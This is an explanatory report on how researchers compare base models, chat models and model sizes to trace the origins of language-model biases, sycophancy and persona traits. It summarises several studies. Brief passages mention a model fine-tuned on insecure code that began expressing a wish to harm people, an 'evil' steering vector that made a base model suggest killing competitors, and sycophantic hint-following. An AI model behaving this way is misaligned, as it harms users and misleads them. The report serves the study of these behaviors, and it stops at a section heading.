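# Comparing Base Models, Chat Models and Model Sizes to Find Where a Language Model's Behavior Comes From

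## Base models, chat models and model sizes: what each comparison can show

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers build one in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. During post-training, which is far shorter, developers turn it into an assistant, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The finished model often has tendencies that nobody set out to teach it. For example, it may agree with a user's mistaken opinion or make errors of judgment that psychologists have observed in people.

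To find out where a tendency in a language model came from, researchers compare the pretrained model with its post-trained versions, and small models with large ones from the same family. This matters in practice because a bias learned from the pretraining text needs a different fix from one introduced when the developer rewarded the wrong replies.

### How a model is made

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every step in making one model family at the Allen Institute for AI, and published what each step produced. They pretrained the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A stage called midtraining then added 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. A third stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, extended the length of text the model can handle. The result is a base model, which has been trained only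 to predict the next token of a large text corpus and has not yet been trained as an assistant. Given a question, a base model continues the text, sometimes with an answer and sometimes with more questions, as on an exam paper.

The "only" in that definition may be too strong. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into the midtraining text to prepare the model for later training.

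The training that follows has three stages, which *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project of the same institute, describes in detail. That project started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to about 939,000 prompts. It is still trained to predict the next token, but on an assistant's replies instead of web text.

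Preference training comes next. It uses judgments of which of two responses is better, and Lambert and colleagues used about 354,000 of them. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the judgments and then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Lambert and colleagues chose for its simplicity, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

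The final stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the model receives a reward only if the answer is right. This works for mathematics and for instructions like "write exactly three paragraphs", where a program can count the paragraphs. A model that has gone through post-training and answers as an assistant is a chat model. Papers also call it an instruct, aligned or instruction-tuned model.

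At the end of each stage, the developer can save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A base model and the checkpoints trained from its weights form a lineage. Lineages are useful because a stage can improve some abilities and worsen others. In the smallest Tülu 3 model, the average score on six safety tests was 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 after RLVR. Meanwhile, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.5 to 42.0 to 43.7. Someone with only the final model could not tell that preference training produced most of the gain in mathematics, or that safety had been higher after SFT.

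### Which checkpoints are public

A model's size is its number of parameters, the count of those adjustable numbers: 7B means seven billion. Models of one family that differ in number of parameters and, ideally, in nothing else form a size series. The families that matter most for comparisons are these:

| Family | Public sizes | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | eight, from 70M to 12B | base only, 154 snapshots per model |
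| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | base, SFT, DPO, final |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7B, 32B | base, SFT, DPO, final |
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT, DPO, final (on Llama 3.1 base models) |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | base and chat |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | base and chat |
| Qwen3 | 32B | chat, no base |

Pythia is the cleanest series for comparing model sizes. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained all eight sizes on the same text in the same order, and kept design choices constant even where they expected those choices to hurt the small models. One exception was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the weights. It fell from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest. Snapshots saved during training showed that, about 45% of the way through, models with 2.8 billion or more parameters began to do better on tasks whose terms were frequent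 in the pretraining text. This link was largely absent from smaller models and earlier snapshots. Pythia's weakness for this report is that it includes no chat models.

Researchers who want to compare a model across every stage of post-training use OLMo and Tülu. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training, examined the OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 lineages stage by stage, along with the older Tülu 2 and Zephyr. Meta's release, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), includes models from before and after post-training but none from the stages between.

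The Qwen3 base models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, look suitable for comparing sizes. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) lists five of them between 0.6B and 14B. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), however, the developers made the small chat models by distillation, which means training them to imitate larger models. Small and large Qwen3 chat models therefore differ in training method as well as size.

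Base models are not rare. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, lists 41 entries from 17 families without trying to be exhaustive. But the leading commercial models are mostly missing from any such list. OpenAI once sold access to the base versions of GPT-3. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI replaced them with babbage-002 and davinci-002 and said it had no plans to release further models through the interface that served them. In *Deprecations*, it then scheduled both replacements to shut down on 28 September 2026. A commenter on the forum post *Model access for third parties* recalls that outsiders could once get access to GPT-4's base model by sending a Slack message, but that few wanted it because it was much less useful than the chat model.

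Most of the evidence comes from open models of up to about 70B parameters. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, ran one of the broadest comparisons so far, and their best-scoring model was Qwen2.5-72B. They note that no larger base models are available in the latest Qwen generations. Llama 3.1 405B is the obvious exception, but it is expensive to run. Applying a finding from these models to a commercial one is an extrapolation, because the commercial model may differ in post-training as well as size. When Lambert and colleagues checked a popular public ranking of chat models in November 2024, none of the top 50 had released its post-training data.

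### Measuring a bias

To compare cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment that psychologists have catalogued in people) in two checkpoints, researchers usually compute a bias score for each. The score is the difference between the model's answers to a prompt with a biasing element and its answers to a matched neutral prompt, usually scaled from -1 to 1.

Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, gives a simple case. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, use a test in which the model plays a quality manager at a semiconductor company, who must decide what share of the testing equipment to give to a new protocol. The neutral prompt asks for the allocation and offers options from 0% to 100%. The biased prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%, and then puts the same question. In its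 simplified form the score is

$$m(a_1, a_2, k) = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

where $a_1$ is the answer to the neutral prompt, $a_2$ the answer to the biased one, and $k$ is either 1 or -1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people. Suppose a model picks 40% on the neutral prompt and 60% after the anchor. With $k = -1$ the score is 20/60, or 0.33. If it picks 40% both times, the score is zero. For tests with a fixed set of options, Itzhak and colleagues use a simpler version: the share of biased prompts on which the model picks a target option, minus the share of neutral prompts on which it does.

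Because of the division in the formula, two shifts of 20 points can get different bias scores. A move from 10% to 30% scores 0.67, while a move from 70% to 90% scores 0.22. If post-training changes a model's neutral answer, its bias score can therefore change even though the anchor still moves the answer by the same number of points.

Base models are harder to test because they may ramble where a chat model would pick an option. Researchers often use a logit readout instead, which takes the model's answer from the probabilities it gives the answer options, not from the text it writes. But those probabilities can depend on how the prompt is laid out.

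### Changing one factor at a time

Each of these comparisons works like a controlled experiment, in which one factor changes, the rest stay fixed, and any difference in the result is attributed to the factor that changed. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a study of AI advice in decision-making, compares Llama 3.1 8B with its chat version. The two share an architecture, so a difference in their behavior isolates the combined effect of everything Meta did in post-training. The study also tested a GPT model and a Claude model, but this comparison was impossible for them because nobody outside the companies can observe those models before post-training.

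Comparing a base model with its chat version shows the combined effect of post-training, so it cannot separate SFT from preference training. Separating them requires intermediate checkpoints from the same lineage. A series of base models of different sizes holds the training text fixed and varies the number of parameters. To test the effect of the pretraining text, researchers must either change that text or put different base models through the same post-training, a design known as cross-tuning. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of a Pythia run after replacing most masculine pronouns with feminine ones, and gender bias fell on a benchmark designed to measure it. Experiments that change the pretraining text are the most convincing, but they are also the rarest because pretraining is so expensive.

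Comparisons between models also have to account for chance. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B OLMo model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the newly added weights. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, was 0.45, 0.46 and 0.45. The scores for negativity bias, the habit of giving bad news extra weight, were -0.03, -0.68 and 0.10. Of the 32 biases they scored in this model, only status-quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) varied more across the three runs, and most varied far less. Still, someone who trained only one model could have reported a strong reverse bias or none at all, so a bias score from one pair of checkpoints is weak evidence until the training is repeated with other seeds.

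Now suppose the scores are free of noise. Even then a researcher can go badly wrong by looking at too few models. Take an invented family with two sizes, each with a base and a chat version, and these bias scores:

| | Base | Chat | Effect of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.05 | 0.35 | +0.30 |
| 70B | 0.20 | 0.10 | -0.10 |
| Effect of size | +0.15 | -0.25 | |

At 7B, post-training raises the score by 0.30. At 70B it lowers the score by 0.10. Among base models the larger one is more biased, by 0.15, and among chat models it is less biased, by 0.25. The gap between the two post-training effects is the interaction:

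$$(0.10 - 0.20) - (0.35 - 0.05) = -0.40$$

Subtracting the two size effects gives the same number, -0.25 - 0.15 = -0.40. If the interaction were zero, post-training would have the same effect at both sizes, and a single number could describe it. Here the average effect over the two sizes is +0.10, which doesn't describe the effect at either size.

A researcher who compares only two of the four cells would reach different conclusions depending on which two. The 7B pair suggests that post-training creates the bias, but the 70B pair suggests that post-training removes it. Comparing the two base models suggests that scale makes the bias worse, while comparing the two chat models suggests that scale removes it. The small base model and the large chat model differ by only 0.05, which suggests that little happens. The small chat model and the large base model differ in both size and post-training,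 so comparing them can't show the effect of either. Three cells aren't enough either. Adding the 7B post-training effect to the 70B base score predicts 0.50 for the 70B chat model, but the actual score is 0.10.

The numbers are made up, but such reversals do occur. In Tülu 3, preference training raised the MATH score by 10.5 points at 8B and by 8.6 at 70B, but lowered it by 3.5 at 405B. Lambert and colleagues released a separate set of preference data for each size, so this reversal can't be attributed to size alone. Reversals also occur between model families. Itzhak and colleagues measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, on logically valid arguments. Fine-tuning raised the score of T5, an older Google model, from -0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to -0.32.

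Researchers who find a difference between two checkpoints explain it in one of four ways:

- Pretraining sets the behavior: the tendency is already in the base model, perhaps too faint to measure, and post-training mainly changes how strongly it comes out.
- Post-training creates the behavior: the example responses, preference judgments and rewards teach the model something that the base model did not have.
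- Model size decides: the behavior appears, grows or fades as the number of parameters rises, whatever the stage of training.
- The test or the labels produce the difference: it comes from the prompt format, the scoring, or a "base" checkpoint that has already seen assistant data, and the models' underlying tendencies may not differ at all.

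## The case that pretraining sets the behavior

Pretraining text contains flattery, blunt criticism, careful arguments and sloppy arguments. A base model has to learn the patterns behind all of these to predict the text well. On the view that pretraining sets the behavior, fine-tuning mainly makes some of these patterns far more likely than others.

The claim that pretraining sets the behavior has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that pretraining supplies the range of behaviors a model can show. The stronger version is that pretraining also determines which of those behaviors the finished assistant shows, so two developers who fine-tune the same base model on different data will end up with much the same biases. Most of the evidence supports the weaker version, but only the stronger one would give a developer a reason not to rewrite the fine-tuning data.

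### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, while alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

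To test whether pretraining sets a model's behavior, "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with other assistants of early 2023 on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples.

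This is good evidence that a base model needs little training to give useful answers, but it isn't direct evidence about biases. GPT-4 still won 57% of its comparisons, and good results from a small training set don't rule out further gains from a larger one. The content of the examples also mattered. In a side experiment, a 7B model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality scored half a point higher on a six-point scale than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers.

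Later papers have criticized the hypothesis as vague. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early studies showed only that superficial methods can align a model to a certain degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis measure different things. Some count how few examples a model needs, some count how few parameters have to change, and others show that a well-designed prompt can align a model without any training.

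A more recent version of the view talks about characters instead of formats. It comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, from real people to fictional robots, because predicting what a character will say next requires a model of that character. Post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In a strict form of this idea, fine-tuning works roughly like updating a probability on evidence:

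$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{character}) \times \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{character})$$

Here $P(\text{character})$ is the weight that pretraining gave a character, $x_i$ is a training prompt, and $y_i$ is the response the model learns to give. Each example raises the weight of the characters who would have written it. Post-training can make a rare character dominant, but not one that pretraining gave zero weight.

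This would explain some otherwise odd results. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who plants security holes on purpose is more likely than most people to be malicious, so on this account the code examples made the model more likely to take on a malicious character.

Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict form goes too far, and they describe the extent to which post-training is elicitation as "very poorly understood". They cite evidence on both sides. Models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, which suggests that post-training adds little. But small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appear to learn the skill from scratch.

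Even if the strict form were true, developers would still have a lot of influence over a model's behavior. Two companies could select quite different characters from the same base model by fine-tuning it on different examples. Testing this requires fine-tuning the same base model on different data and comparing the results.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues ran this experiment on cognitive biases. They start from a causal graph in which a model acquires latent bias during pretraining. Nobody observes this bias directly, but it shapes the observed bias, which appears in the model's answers. They assume that the random seed affects only the observed bias. The open question is how much the instruction data (the examples used for SFT) contributes.

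The graph needs a latent bias because the base models show almost no observed bias. The experiment used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and these are their scores before and after the original developers' fine-tuning:

| | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | -0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | -0.32 | -0.03 | 0.50 |
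| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one that is worth more. Of the six base scores, only T5's 0.09 differs significantly from zero, while all six fine-tuned scores do. On its own, this table suggests that fine-tuning creates the biases, and the same three researchers and a fourth reported in 2024 that instruction tuning strengthens them. But on two of the three tests, OLMo's and T5's scores moved in opposite directions. Either their fine-tuning data caused the difference, or the base models already differed in some way that the tests could not detect.

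The three OLMo runs with different random seeds used Tulu-2, a collection of dialogues with an assistant. Before swapping the data, Itzhak and colleagues also made three such runs of T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a single-turn format. Training every weight of models this large is expensive, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

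$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

The factor $s$ is fixed. The rank, the number of columns in $B$, limits how complicated the change can be. Itzhak and colleagues tried ranks from 64 to 512. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2.

Some of T5's scores varied as much between seeds as OLMo's negativity bias did. Its scores for in-group bias (favoring members of one's own group) were -0.04, -0.08 and 0.67, and its scores for the endowment effect (overvaluing something because one owns it) were 0.34, -0.37 and -0.51. OLMo's score for the certainty effect was -0.15 in one run and 0.16 in another. Across all 32 biases, the average spread was only slightly larger than the spread in MMLU scores, but that average includes many biases that stayed close to zero in every run.

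Averaging over seeds should cancel some of this noise. Itzhak and colleagues compared the averages with the scores of the original, fully fine-tuned models and found correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, which they call strong. Squaring these gives 0.24 and 0.35, so the averages account for about a quarter of the variation in the original OLMo scores and about a third in the T5 scores.

They also report that two thirds of the biases keep their original direction or stay within the noise. They treat any score from -0.088 to 0.088 as neutral, so much of that agreement is between pairs of scores near zero. A count from their tables gives 11 biases outside that range for the original fine-tuned OLMo, and a majority of the three seeds reproduced the direction of only 4 of them. For T5, it was 8 of 17.

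Itzhak and colleagues also tuned each base model on the other's instruction data, again with three seeds, for twelve models in all. The two models tuned on Tulu-2 should resemble each other if the instruction data sets the biases, while the two OLMo models should resemble each other if the base model does.

Belief bias on valid arguments shows the clearest result. Whichever dataset they were trained on, all six OLMo models scored below zero, from -0.06 to -0.31, and all six T5 models scored above zero, from 0.06 to 0.11. The certainty effect was less consistent, because most OLMo models scored at or below zero and most T5 models above it, but each group had exceptions.

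To look at all 32 biases together, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and checked which models lay close together. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For a single model it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the models in its own group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. They computed it once with a single score per bias and once with a separate score for each of the 200 scenarios in which they tested a bias:

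| Models grouped by | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |

K-means, which searches for a good split without information about how the models were made, did no better by this measure than sorting them by base model. The base model is therefore probably the largest systematic difference among them. Instruction data mattered less, though its effect was statistically significant at the level of scenarios.

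Still, a silhouette of 0.104 is low. Models built on different base models were on average 12% further apart than models built on the same one, while models trained on different instruction data were 4% further apart than models trained on the same data. So the base model has about three times the effect of the instruction data, but models that share a base still differ nearly as much as models that don't. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, but their results only show that it has a detectable effect on a noisy bias profile.

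The pattern also appeared in models made by other groups. Itzhak and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and three of Mistral 7B, each tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another instruction dataset. Grouping by base model gave a silhouette of 0.096 and grouping by dataset gave 0.014. They mark neither value as significant, and significance would be hard to reach with six models. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect split would come up by chance one time in ten.

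### What the swap could not test

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) as well as pretraining text, and T5 has 11 billion parameters to OLMo's 7 billion. Any of these differences could explain why their bias profiles differ. Llama-2 and Mistral are a better match because both are 7B models with broadly similar designs, and the result also holds for them, which supports it. But neither comparison can show that the pretraining text is responsible for the difference in bias.

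Tice and colleagues (2026, cited by Marks and colleagues) also changed the pretraining text, as Biderman and colleagues did with their pronoun swap. Giving more weight to descriptions of AI systems behaving badly made the finished assistant behave worse, and giving more weight to descriptions of good behavior had the opposite effect. This is direct evidence that the pretraining text affects behavior, although it concerns how an assistant behaves as an AI, not whether it is prone to anchoring or belief bias.

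The shortcuts in the fine-tuning are a bigger problem. Itzhak and colleagues checked their LoRA versions mainly on MMLU, where they recovered more than 85% of the original fine-tuning's improvement. The LoRA versions reproduced the biases much less well. The original fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50 on belief bias for valid arguments, 0.90 on in-group bias and 0.86 on status-quo bias, while the LoRA versions trained on the reduced Flan data averaged 0.10, 0.19 and 0.19.

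Both sets of models started from the same T5 weights and learned from the same collection of data, so something about the fuller training made these biases several times larger, whether it was the extra examples or the freedom to change every weight. The cross-tuned models didn't get this fuller training, so the experiment will tend to underestimate how much fine-tuning can do. The Llama-2 and Mistral results partly address this problem because the makers of those models trained all the weights, but there are only six such models.

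The experiment also swapped only SFT data, and the models had no preference training or RLVR. Today's assistants go through both, and rewarding a model for pleasing users might change a bias much more than swapping example responses does. The experiment therefore supports a claim about one stage of post-training in models of 7 to 11 billion parameters. It doesn't show how much of a base model's bias remains after the other stages.

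### Persona vectors in a base model

Researchers can also look inside a base model for traces of a trait before any post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using the public checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 model. They adapted Anthropic's persona vector method. A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Anthropic describes these vectors as controlling the model's character traits.

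The original method prompts a chat model to behave in a certain way, such as being evil. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave them text to continue. The text describes a man named Alex, who is malicious in one version and kind in the other, then stops partway through a situation such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". The researchers combined 20 situations with five phrasings of the description. GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 on how strongly it showed the intended trait and on coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both.

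For the continuations that passed, they recorded the average activations at one layer. The persona vector is the average for the malicious Alex minus the average for the kind one:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$$

To test whether the vector does anything, they added it to the activations while the model wrote about new situations, with no description of Alex's character:

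$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + c\,\mu\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength. Adding a vector to the activations in this way is called steering. For most traits in the base model, $c$ was 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as a typical activation, which is a strong push.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract vectors that steered the model after only 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens. At earlier checkpoints the model could not write coherently enough for the method to work, so the directions may have formed even sooner. In one example, from a checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, the prompt was "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business". Without steering, the model continued that he would be producing things nobody else could. With the evil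 vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

The other traits they studied were sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. Humor was the exception, because its vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining. To check whether any large push would have the same effect, they also tried random directions and vectors built from the same continuations with the labels shuffled. The real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large.

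Moskvoretskii and colleagues then added vectors from base checkpoints to the finished chat model, and the vectors still shifted its behavior toward the trait. Vectors from later in pretraining generally worked better. Post-training changed how strongly the model responded, and the response fell most after DPO, the preference-training stage that cross-tuning had left out. They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

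That explanation is too simple, partly because it is unclear whether a single direction persists. The earliest vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) with the vector from the end of pretraining. Two random directions in such a large space would be far less similar, but these vectors are still far from identical. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil vector from descriptions, dialogues and short stories, the three versions had cosine similarities below 0.5 with each other, yet each could steer the model. Evidently, many directions push a model toward evil, so an early vector may steer the chat model without being one that the chat model relies on.

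The results also held only in part for Apertus-8B, an open model with a different data mix and tokenizer. Vectors from its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, could already steer that checkpoint. But evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus chat model. For that trait, most of the base checkpoints would have been a poor guide to the chat model's behavior.

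### Having a trait in reserve

Even if the evil direction did pass unchanged from the base model to the chat model, that wouldn't show that the base model tends to be evil. Without steering, the Olmo 3 base model scored 1.5 out of 100 for evil on the prompts about Alex, and adding the vector raised the score by 11.2 points on average. A model that has to predict crime novels needs some way to represent malice. This makes the trait available, but something else, such as a prompt or further training, is needed for it to appear in the model's answers.

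Persona vectors are therefore good evidence for the weaker claim that pretraining supplies the range of traits an assistant can express, but they don't show that pretraining determines which trait it will express. The evidence for latent bias has a similar limit. Itzhak and colleagues infer this bias from how models behave after fine-tuning, since the base models score near zero on the tests in their table. A stronger test would be to measure something in the base model, use that to predict which way a bias will go, and only then fine-tune.

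Studies of models that follow a hint toward a wrong answer more directly connect what a base model contains with what a chat model does, but their results conflict. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five base models almost never followed such hints, and concluded that post-training largely shapes the tendency. A few months later, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that most base models do follow hints when the prompt is plain text. In chat format, most of them rarely answer correctly even without a hint, so there are few right answers for a hint to change. Fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, made it follow hints about as often as a model trained on 939,000. This is the best support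 so far for the idea that fine-tuning brings out a tendency already present in the base model, though it covers only multiple-choice questions and one kind of error.

A preference that Marks and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to explain this way. They gave the model a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and stopped the text just before the result. One task was a simple probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and the other asked for help poisoning a city's water. When heads meant the probability problem, the model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. They found the same lean across 50 versions of the prompt. The base model that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was built from typically gave heads and tails about 50% each.

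## The case that post-training creates the behavior

If post-training creates a behavior, the base model should lack it and the chat model should have it, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the coin. Decision biases are a good place to look for more cases, because psychologists already have pairs of questions that differ only in an irrelevant detail. On several of these pairs, base models show almost no bias, while their fine-tuned versions make the same mistakes as people.

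### Three biases before and after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapts three classic experiments for language models. It tests each bias with neutral control prompts and with treatment prompts that contain the biasing element. The bias score is the difference between the two sets of prompts in how often the model picks a target option. A journal version followed in 2024, and three of the four researchers later ran the cross-tuning experiment.

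The decoy effect is a shift in choice caused by adding an option nobody should want. In one control prompt, the model chooses between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60. The treatment prompt adds a decoy that is worse than the second phone on both counts, such as a $400 phone with a rating of 50. People tend to shift toward the second phone, even though they have learned nothing new about it. In a reversed version, the decoy is meant to favor the cheaper phone instead.

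To test for the certainty effect, the control prompt offers a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment prompt offers a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a guaranteed $3,000. The first option is worth more on average in both prompts ($800 against $750, then $3,200 against $3,000), but many people switch to the second when it is guaranteed.

In the belief bias prompts, a model judges whether an argument is logically valid. A control argument uses invented words: "all zint are thade" and "some thade are snaff things", therefore some zint are snaff. The treatment version has the same invalid form but is about diamonds, gems and transparent things. Its conclusion is true, which makes the argument tempting to accept. The two belief scores, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones, measure how much more accurate a model is when the believability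 of the conclusion points to the right answer.

Itzhak and colleagues tested three model families. The OpenAI family consisted of the GPT-3 base model davinci, the instruction-tuned davinci-002, and davinci-003, which also had RLHF. The other two were T5 with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5, and Mistral 7B with Mistral-Instruct.

| | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
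|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | -0.15 | -0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| davinci-002 | -0.13 | -0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| davinci-003 | -0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | -0.15 | 0.09 | -0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | -0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | -0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | -0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The fine-tuned model scores higher than its base in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Some of the differences are large. Davinci-003, for example, scores 0.67 on the certainty effect, far outside the range of -0.15 to 0.16 that different random seeds produced in OLMo.

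Only Flan-T5's score on the expensive decoy fell. Flan-T5 picked the expensive product almost every time without a decoy, so adding one couldn't make that product more popular, and on some prompts Flan-T5 switched to the decoy. Four of the increases were not statistically significant: Flan-T5's on the certainty effect, Mistral-Instruct's on the cheaper decoy, and davinci-002's on the expensive decoy and on valid arguments.

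The T5 and Mistral comparisons are better evidence of the cause than the GPT-3 comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues describe instruction tuning as the only difference between those base models and their fine-tuned versions, so training on example responses was apparently enough to produce the biases without preference training. The rise in the certainty effect from davinci-002 to davinci-003 seems to come from RLHF, but OpenAI never published the details of how it trained either model.

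Itzhak and colleagues also tested GPT-4, with one example question in each prompt. It scored higher on the expensive decoy than davinci-003 did in the same format (0.38 versus 0.00), but lower on the certainty effect (0.20 versus 0.43). Without GPT-4's base model for comparison, we can't tell how much post-training contributed to these scores.

### Were the base models answering at random?

A model scores zero if it is unbiased, for example if it takes the better gamble 90% of the time in both conditions, but also if it ignores the question and picks at random. If the base models were picking at random, the table shows only that instruction tuning taught them to answer the question, and the bias may already have been present before tuning.

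For davinci, this is very likely what happened in the decoy test. A model that chooses at random picks the target half the time when there are two options and a third of the time when there are three, which gives a score of 1/3 - 1/2, or -0.17. Davinci scored -0.15 and -0.17. Itzhak and colleagues found that it almost always chose the last option. Since they put the options in every possible order, that habit gives the same score as random choice. T5's -0.15 on the cheaper decoy also looks like chance, though they don't report the same habit for T5. The score on the expensive decoy therefore rises from -0.15 in davinci to -0.02 in davinci-003 because the model starts to read the options. The rise isn't evidence of a decoy effect, because davinci-003's score is about zero.

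Itzhak and colleagues tried to rule out random answers by adding answered example questions to the prompt. The examples, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, showed the format without revealing anything about the bias. Most base models still had low scores, but Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct scored without examples. The examples did this without changing the model's weights, so at least for this bias in this model, fine-tuning brought out a tendency that was already there.

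The low scores of the other base models only moderately support the view that post-training creates the behavior. An example about shirts shows a model how to reply without teaching it to follow an argument. Among the three GPT-3 models, belief bias rose with accuracy on the logic questions, so a model may need some grasp of the task before it can make humanlike errors. Itzhak and colleagues also scored the two groups differently, using a logit readout for the base models and written answers for the fine-tuned ones.

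Still, learning the task doesn't always seem to make a model more biased. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the GPT models on the logic questions, at 84%, but its belief scores of 0.07 and 0.49 were both lower than davinci-003's. If competence alone brought out the bias, GPT-4 should have been more biased than davinci-003.

### A preference for "no"

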